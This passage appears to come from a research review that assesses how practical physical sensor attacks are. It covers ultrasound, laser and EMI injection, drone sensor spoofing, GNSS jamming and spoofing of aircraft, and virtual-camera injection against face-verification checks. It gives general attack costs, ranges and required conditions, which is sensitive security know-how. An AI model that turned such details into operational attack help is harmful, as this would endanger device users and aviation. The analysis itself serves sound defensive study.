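Photographing a screen costs almost nothing. Most other attacks need equipment, preparation and a way to get close to the target, and these requirements vary greatly between attacks.

### Distance, cost and knowledge

Xiao and colleagues at Zhejiang University rate published attacks on four measures: how much the attacker must know about the sensor, the longest demonstrated range, and the cost and size of the equipment. A higher score means an easier attack. A range of 10 centimetres or less scores 1, and a range of more than 10 metres scores 5. Equipment that costs more than $10,000 scores 1, and equipment that costs less than $100 scores 5. The size scale runs from a fixed installation to a hand-held device.

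| Route | Longest range in the survey | Equipment | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound at microphones | About 20 m | Under $100 to $10,000, hand-held to fixed | Long range usually means bulkier equipment |
| Sound at motion sensors | 7.7 m | Usually includes an audio amplifier | Finding the resonant frequency |
| Laser at microphones | 25 m | $1,000 to $5,000 | Keeping the beam on a tiny opening |
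| Laser that dazzles a light sensor | Over 10 m | Under $100, hand-held | Aim, and it only disrupts the reading |
| Electromagnetic interference (EMI) through the air | Often 10 cm or less | Often over $10,000, and bulky | Alignment, and finding the right frequency |
| EMI along a cable | Over 10 m | $100 to over $10,000 | Access to the wiring, and finding the right frequency |

The survey's figure for lasers is a quarter of the 110 metres that Sugawara and colleagues reached in a corridor with a telephoto lens, but both distances score 5 on the scale.

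Ultrasonic attacks require no knowledge of the specific microphone, because nearly all microphones share the necessary distortion. Sound attacks on motion sensors require knowing the chip's resonant frequency, and EMI attacks require knowing the resonant frequency of the target's wires. Attackers usually find these by testing a range of frequencies on an identical device. The ratings cover only knowledge of the sensor. An attacker who can make any microphone record a command still has to know which voice assistant the device uses and which commands it accepts.

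### Why a record distance and a success rate don't combine

Song and Mittal's ultrasonic commands worked in every attempt on a phone three metres away, and another team reached about 20 metres. Because the teams used different equipment and the signal weakens quickly with distance, the three-metre result doesn't show that ultrasonic commands would work every time at 20 metres.

The amplitude of sound that spreads freely is inversely proportional to distance, so a tone's amplitude at 20 metres is a tenth of what it is at two. The recorded command comes from the term in the microphone's response that squares the incoming signal, so its voltage is a hundred times smaller. To compensate, the attacker needs ten times the amplitude at the source, or a hundred times the power. The air also absorbs some of the ultrasound, so the attacker needs even more power.

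The same caution applies to cost and size. Each row in the table covers several experiments, so the cheapest device in a row may not be the one that reached the longest distance.

Radio interference with cameras has been demonstrated only at much shorter range than ultrasonic attacks, which have worked from up to 20 metres. In the tests in *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, the antenna was 5 to 20 centimetres from the sensor, and at 20 centimetres the interference no longer produced coloured strips in the image.

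A stronger transmitter would help, but perhaps not enough. The paper attributes the weakening to the inverse-square law, by which power falls with the square of the distance. By that law, an attacker 5 metres away would need 30 kilowatts to match the effect of the paper's usual 3-watt signal at 5 centimetres. The actual requirement may be higher, because the law holds only well away from an antenna. At the wavelengths tested, 3 to 12 metres, fields this close to an antenna generally weaken faster than the law predicts. A directional antenna would reduce the power needed, but it would be large at these wavelengths.

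An attacker with similar equipment would therefore have to hide the transmitter on the car or right beside a fixed camera. This makes the attack more like one that requires brief physical contact than one carried out from a distance.

The paper also says that attackers can use ordinary commercial equipment and need no specialised knowledge. This seems to conflict with the ratings by Xiao and colleagues, who describe the equipment as generally expensive and the attacks as dependent on details of the target. Anyone can buy a signal generator and an amplifier, but they may be expensive, and the buyer still needs to know which frequency to use.

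### Aiming at a target that moves

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed 121 papers and make the fullest case for doubting that these attacks are practical. Attacks with sound or EMI need a source close to the sensor and precisely aligned with it. Background noise, shielding, and how the sensor is mounted can all spoil the effect. Lasers and infrared lamps are also hard to aim. Xiao and colleagues agree about lasers, noting that a long-range attack often needs a tripod even when the laser fits in one hand.

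This objection is serious for a car on a motorway but weak for stationary devices such as a smart speaker, a security camera or a charging phone. Some attacks on moving targets also need little aiming. The heat lamps described earlier disrupted thermal cameras passing at up to 40 kilometres an hour, because a lamp only has to come into the camera's view.

An attack on a moving target often has to succeed repeatedly. A car's tracking software tolerates an occasional missed object, so an attacker has to keep a pedestrian hidden over successive frames. If an attack has a 90% chance of working in each frame, independently of the others, it has only a 53% chance of working in six successive frames. One team that tried to mislead a car's predictions of other vehicles' movements found that attacking six frames was substantially harder than attacking one.

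Attackers can sometimes exploit the car's prediction software, however. Zhang, Luo and colleagues report that it remains difficult to make a modern lidar detect a false object less than five metres away, roughly where it would have to be to cause hard braking directly. But an attacker could create a moving false vehicle farther away, and the software might predict a collision from its path, causing the car to brake.

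Zhang, Luo and colleagues list 59 attacks on object detection or positioning, but only 4 were tested against a system that combined several sensors. The other 55 have not been shown either to work or to fail on such a system.

### Favourable conditions and prior study

Kim, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, in *A Systematic Study of Physical Sensor Attack Hardness*, reported ten known attacks to the developers of three popular open-source flight programs for drones. Some developers replied that newer hardware and well-tuned filters would stop the attacks, while others said the problem was for hardware designers to solve.

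At first, the team's own results seemed to support the developers. The team studied 12 attacks (six types at two strengths) and could not reproduce six of them. In an outdoor test, counterfeit GPS signals did not shift a vehicle's estimated position. The vehicle's receiver also used other satellite systems, and its software relied partly on motion sensors. The attack worked only after the team fitted an older receiver that used GPS alone and set the software to give more weight to satellite positions.

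The team then built a program that varied the simulated vehicle's type, sensors, software, settings, flight mode and surroundings to find what each attack required. The attacks each needed 4.4 kinds of conditions on average, many of which the original papers had not mentioned. Eleven of the 12 attacks succeeded once the team met these conditions and adjusted the strength and timing of the false signals.

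Favourable conditions matter, but they may be common. Kim and colleagues checked 30,059 logs from real users and found that, on average, 57.08% of the configurations met an attack's requirements. For the GPS attack that had failed outdoors, the figure was 60.8%.

These percentages estimate how many drones would be at risk if an attacker managed to falsify their sensor readings, so they don't show that an attacker could bring down more than half of all drones. The simulations start with readings that are already false, which leaves out the problem of getting a signal to the drone. Half of the attacks are also worst cases, in which the attacker completely falsifies every sensor of one kind. Nobody had demonstrated this with sound, because the several tones it requires interfere with one another.

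The study also shows why an attacker would benefit from examining an identical device beforehand. In a simulated attack on the compass, a drone running a recent version of one flight program showed no ill effects, but it lost height with an older version and crashed with a still older one. An attacker who doesn't know which version a drone runs can't predict the outcome. This is less of an obstacle with a mass-market phone because the attacker can buy the same model, although individual chips still differ slightly.

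### Cheaper equipment and shared cables

The survey by Xiao and colleagues shows that some attacks are already cheap and suggests ways to reduce the cost of others, such as generating single tones with a smartphone or replacing laboratory instruments with a phone-sized software radio. Many attacks would still need an amplifier, and more power means higher costs, bulkier equipment and some danger to the attacker. The survey sorts attacks by price but doesn't follow prices over time, so it doesn't establish the claim, often made by those who take the attacks more seriously, that equipment is getting cheaper.

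Attacks through shared cables are more practical, because interference travels along a wire with little loss and doesn't need to be aimed. Attacks on touchscreens through a charging cable have worked at distances of one to five metres with equipment costing $100 to $5,000. The attacker still has to connect to the same wiring and find a frequency that affects the device. That connection would be easier to get through a tampered public charging point than through a socket in a stranger's home.

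An attack that uses a device's own parts doesn't have to reach the sensor from a distance. A phone's speaker, for example, can disturb its accelerometer. Researchers have also made capacitors, a common circuit component, emit ultrasound that a microphone picks up. As an idea for future research, Xiao and colleagues suggest that a drone's motors might be made to disturb its motion sensors, so that an attacker would not have to aim at a fast-moving drone.

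### False positions in the air

The experiments with sound, light, EMI, Wi-Fi sensing and sensor wiring described so far were all demonstrations by researchers, and none is a confirmed case of malicious use. This is weak evidence that malicious use hasn't happened, because a voice assistant would record a command injected by laser in much the same way as a spoken one.

Satellite positioning, by contrast, has been disrupted outside the laboratory, and aviation has the best records. GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming* describes a report that Sweden and five neighbouring countries submitted to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). The report attributes the disruption of nearly 123,000 flights between January and April 2025 to Russian interference, which it traces to Kaliningrad, St Petersburg, Smolensk and Rostov. In April, interference affected more than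 27% of flights in the region, and over 40% in some areas.

That total includes both jamming, which makes a position unavailable, and spoofing, which makes it false. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recorded about 6,000 incidents of spoofing alone in 2025, a quarter of them during approach to an airport. The RNT Foundation, which campaigns for backups to satellite navigation, reports these figures in *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), its summary of an *Aviation Week* article. According to the article, the true number is believed to be 50 times higher.

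A correction by a factor of 50 is less implausible than it sounds. Slides from a September 2026 workshop, published by ICAO (2026), give a pilot reporting ratio of 2.6% to 8.1% for the months from December 2025 to May 2026. If this is the share of detected interference that pilots reported, there were 12 to 38 events for every report. A factor of 50 would correspond to a ratio of 2%.

According to RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, the airline association IATA found that interference with satellite navigation in regions including Eastern Europe and the Middle East was 193% higher in 2025 than in 2023. The affected area has also grown. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference* (2026) adds airspace around Iceland, Greenland, Argentina, Brazil, India and Myanmar to the regions on EASA's list.

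The effects of spoofing can outlast the false signal. The ICAO slides include an analysis of 397 transatlantic flights that had been spoofed over the Black Sea. Aircraft broadcast a number showing how far others can trust their reported position, where 0 means no useful guarantee and 7 means the error should be less than about 370 metres. About 74% of the flights were back at 7 or above once they left the affected area, but about 10% were still at 0 when they reached the ocean after crossing Europe. A system that trusts satellite positions again as soon as the interference ends could therefore use bad data.

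Sources differ on how dangerous GPS interference is to aircraft. Latvia recorded hundreds of cases, but its aviation authorities said flights remained safe because aircraft use several navigation systems at once, according to bb.lv's *Latvia Reports Hundreds of GPS Interferences in the Sky* (2026). The RNT Foundation says interference has already caused deaths. Fatal accidents of all kinds remain rare, with eight in 38.7 million flights in 2025, according to Careen's *Safe Flight Operations in a more fragmented and conflicted world*, an IATA briefing. That total doesn't show how many, if any, involved interference.

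Spoofing can delay flights even when backup systems keep them safe. *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*, a November 2026 article by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that spoofing near Dallas in 2022 delayed more than 230 departures and forced pilots to rely on ground-based navigation and radar guidance. GAO found that the US aviation regulator still does not continuously monitor for such signals, so it can investigate only after someone reports a problem. GAO also warns that interference can be accidental, as when a truck driver disrupted a GPS-based system at Newark Airport in 2012.

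European authorities have moved towards a joint response. In June 2025, 13 member states asked the European Commission for immediate action, which led to EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026). In a July 2026 safety bulletin, EASA (2026) described jamming and spoofing as becoming more severe and more sophisticated.

These records cover disturbances to navigation equipment and include no errors by machine-learning models. They still weaken the general claim that signal attacks are too impractical to use outside a laboratory. In these cases, the signal is in-band, and one transmitter can affect many aircraft at once without being aimed at a particular sensor.

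### Fake cameras in identity checks

Banks and other services often verify a new customer by asking for a short video of their face. An impostor can hold a printed photo, a mask or a screen in front of the camera, which is a *presentation attack*. In an *injection attack*, the impostor bypasses the camera and feeds a video directly into the system.

The usual tool for an injection attack is a virtual camera, a program that appears to other software as an ordinary camera. Such programs have legitimate uses, such as adding effects to video calls. An impostor can use one to play a prepared video of the victim or to replace their own face with the victim's in live video. This does not require opening the phone or computer, whereas replacing the camera's output with a hardware converter does. Both methods work because the receiving software cannot verify where the pixels came from.

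Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues at Verigram, an identity-verification company in Kazakhstan, tried to recognise these programs by their behaviour instead of by examining the picture (*Virtual camera detection*, 2025). During a check, a web page asks the camera to change its picture height and frame rate several times. The page records the settings it requested, those the browser reported, those the camera delivered and how long each change took.

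A real camera has to reconfigure its hardware, which usually takes time, while a virtual one can respond almost at once. In one example, a real camera took about 92 to 95 units of time (presumably milliseconds) to make three of the changes, but under two units to make two others. A virtual camera never took more than 1.6 units, and it stopped changing its picture size halfway through the test. Because speed alone doesn't separate the two, the team trained decision-tree models on all the measurements together.

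The data covered 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 attacks, with a fifth kept for testing. The models ranked sessions well, with an area under the ROC curve above 0.9, but their error rates at particular thresholds were much less encouraging.

| Attacks wrongly accepted | Genuine users wrongly rejected |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 1% | 68.3% |
| 0.1% | 91.7% |

Even the most lenient of these settings rejects about one genuine user in seven, although Kurmankhojayev and colleagues describe the false-positive rate as low. They recommend using the method as one layer among several, so that other checks can catch what it misses. The last row is also uncertain, because a fifth of the attacks is about 562 sessions, and 0.1% of those is less than one session.

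The mix of devices could have made the task look easier than it is. Linux computers accounted for 225 attacks but only 9 genuine sessions, so a model that learned how cameras behave on Linux would do well on those sessions without learning anything about virtual cameras. Testing the model on virtual-camera programs and devices absent from its training data would help show whether this happened. It is also unclear from the paper whether the attacks were real attempts at fraud or staged for the study.

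The method checks only whether the camera is genuine, so a printed photo held in front of a real camera would pass. The team also excluded attacks that overwrite the video after it leaves the camera software, and they acknowledge that a skilled attacker could falsify the answers to the web page's requests.

Error rates like these are a reason to be cautious about the incident counts that identity-verification companies publish. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 sessions are attacks and a company uses the most lenient setting. It would correctly reject 900 attacks but also reject 14,454 genuine users. If it reported every rejection as an attempted attack, its total would be about 15 times the true number. These companies also sell defenses against the attacks they report, and some of their figures don't measure attacks at all. As evidence that the threat is real, Kurmankhojayev and colleagues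 cite a survey by Jumio, another identity-verification company, which found that 72% of consumers worry every day about being misled by synthetic media.

Common test methods would make companies' claims easier to compare. In 2024, CEN, a European standards body, published CEN/TS 18099, a technical specification for detecting injected biometric data. An international standard on the same subject, ISO/IEC 25456, was still in draft in 2025.
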